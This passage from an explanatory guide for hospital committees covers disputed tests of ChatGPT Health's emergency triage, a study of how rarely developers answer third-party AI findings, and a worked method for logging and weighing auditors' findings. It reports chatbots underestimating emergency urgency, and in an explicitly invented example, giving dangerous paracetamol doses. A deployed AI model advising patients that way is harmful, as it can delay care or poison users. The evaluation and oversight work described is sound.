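In a dispute from 2026, outsiders also tested the developer's objection. In February, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that OpenAI's health chatbot had underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. They had written 60 short cases and presented each under 16 conditions, such as a relative playing down the symptoms, for 960 responses in total. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

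OpenAI welcomed the research but replied that people don't use the product this way. According to a spokesperson's statement in Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. OpenAI identified no case that the researchers had scored wrongly, but its claim that the format of the questions had affected the result can be tested.

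Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested it using the original 60 cases. They first worked out from the released data that the 52% comes from only four cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 variants, and the chatbot underestimated the urgency in 33 of the 64 responses, 28 of which were for asthma. The figure did not include the emergencies that ChatGPT Health handled well, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions.

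Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the cases to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording and the answer format. The table shows how often the models' answers to the four emergency cases counted as not urgent enough.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam-style instructions | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
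| Original, without those instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters only | 21% |

OpenAI was therefore right that format matters, but not in the direction its objection suggests. The models scored worst on these cases when patients wrote naturally and got an answer in prose. Many of those answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned. The AI judges that converted prose into letters scored this as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the model did not have, and the patient had no chance to reply.

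The two teams also disagree about the right answer for asthma. Three physicians set the urgency levels for the original study, and Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send the patient in one asthma case to the emergency room. The physician who checked the later study disagreed about the asthma cases. More runs of the chatbot can't resolve this, but a larger panel of emergency doctors could if they judged the cases without seeing any chatbot's answer.

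The main point is still disputed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI did not offer it in their region, so the finding that it gave those 33 answers stands. Their results do undermine using 52% as a general rate for medical emergencies. The press release from the original team's institution, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, is more careful than many headlines, saying that the product may fail to direct users properly in "a significant number of serious cases". *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory questions, but it tested a different product with different questions.

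Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the missing experiment is a conversation in which testers write the patient's answers in advance and the chatbot may ask for them. They also had to correct their own work, so a third party's check needs the same scrutiny as the claims it is meant to settle. An earlier version of their paper, based on 17 cases of their own, found that natural wording improved the models' accuracy by 6.4 points. On the original team's cases, natural wording with free-text answers reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim that natural interaction rescues performance.

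Without waiting for that experiment, a clinic that recommends the chatbot can tell patients with asthma or diabetes to contact emergency services about worsening symptoms, whatever the chatbot advises. Giving this warning takes almost no time or money, so even a small chance that the finding is right justifies it.

### When the developer doesn't answer

Most serious findings about advanced AI models get no visible answer of this kind. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and three colleagues, Belfer Center, November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

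| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of those 211, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with no specific and proportionate company response on the public record | 154 (86%) |

A company's response counted only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and publicly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings received such a response. Governments were slow to act too, with some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

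The analysis is good evidence that outsiders usually can't tell from public documents what happened to a serious finding. The 86% doesn't measure the share of faults that companies left unrepaired, because a company may fix a fault quietly or credit the repair to its own staff. A missing response doesn't show that the finding was right, either. Casper has argued elsewhere for giving auditors more access, so readers who want to rely on the exact figure should look at how the team decided what was proportionate. A hospital that wants to know what happened to a finding has to ask the developer for a dated, written answer and make the purchase depend on getting one.

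### What the committee should record

The committee should also keep its own record of each finding, and start it before opening the report. The example entry below is for the paracetamol finding, and its outcome is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Dangerous paracetamol dose in 7 of 20 attempts on 3 March; model version noted |
| Belief before the report | 20%, from faults in similar products |
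| Belief after the report | 33%; 50% trust in the auditor's work, and a rival employs it |
| Act, and belief needed | Dosing questions blocked for a week; 10% |
| Developer's reply | Puts the rate at 1% or less; supplied no transcripts |
| Check | 100 runs by an outside laboratory; five dangerous answers confirm the fault |
| Outcome | 31 dangerous answers; finding confirmed |

Once the committee has logged enough findings, it can estimate how strongly this auditor's findings count as evidence. Suppose it has received 40 and gave each a prior of about 20%, or odds of 0.25. Checks have confirmed 15 and refuted 15, and 10 are unresolved. Among the resolved findings, the odds of being right are 1, four times the prior odds, so the auditor's findings seem to have a likelihood ratio of about 4. If all ten unresolved findings were false, the ratio would be 2.4, and if all ten were true, it would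 be 6.7. The estimate also depends on the prior. If 20% was too low, the auditor will seem more informative than it is.

The committee should record the developer's denials in the same place, along with the results of any outside checks. If those checks have contradicted eight of the last ten denials, another denial is little reason to lift a block. The committee should also record the consequences of each block, so that it can base its next estimates of *C* and *L* on experience. And it should have the pharmacist check a few findings chosen at random, including some that seemed far-fetched, because checking only the findings it already half believes won't show how often the others were right.
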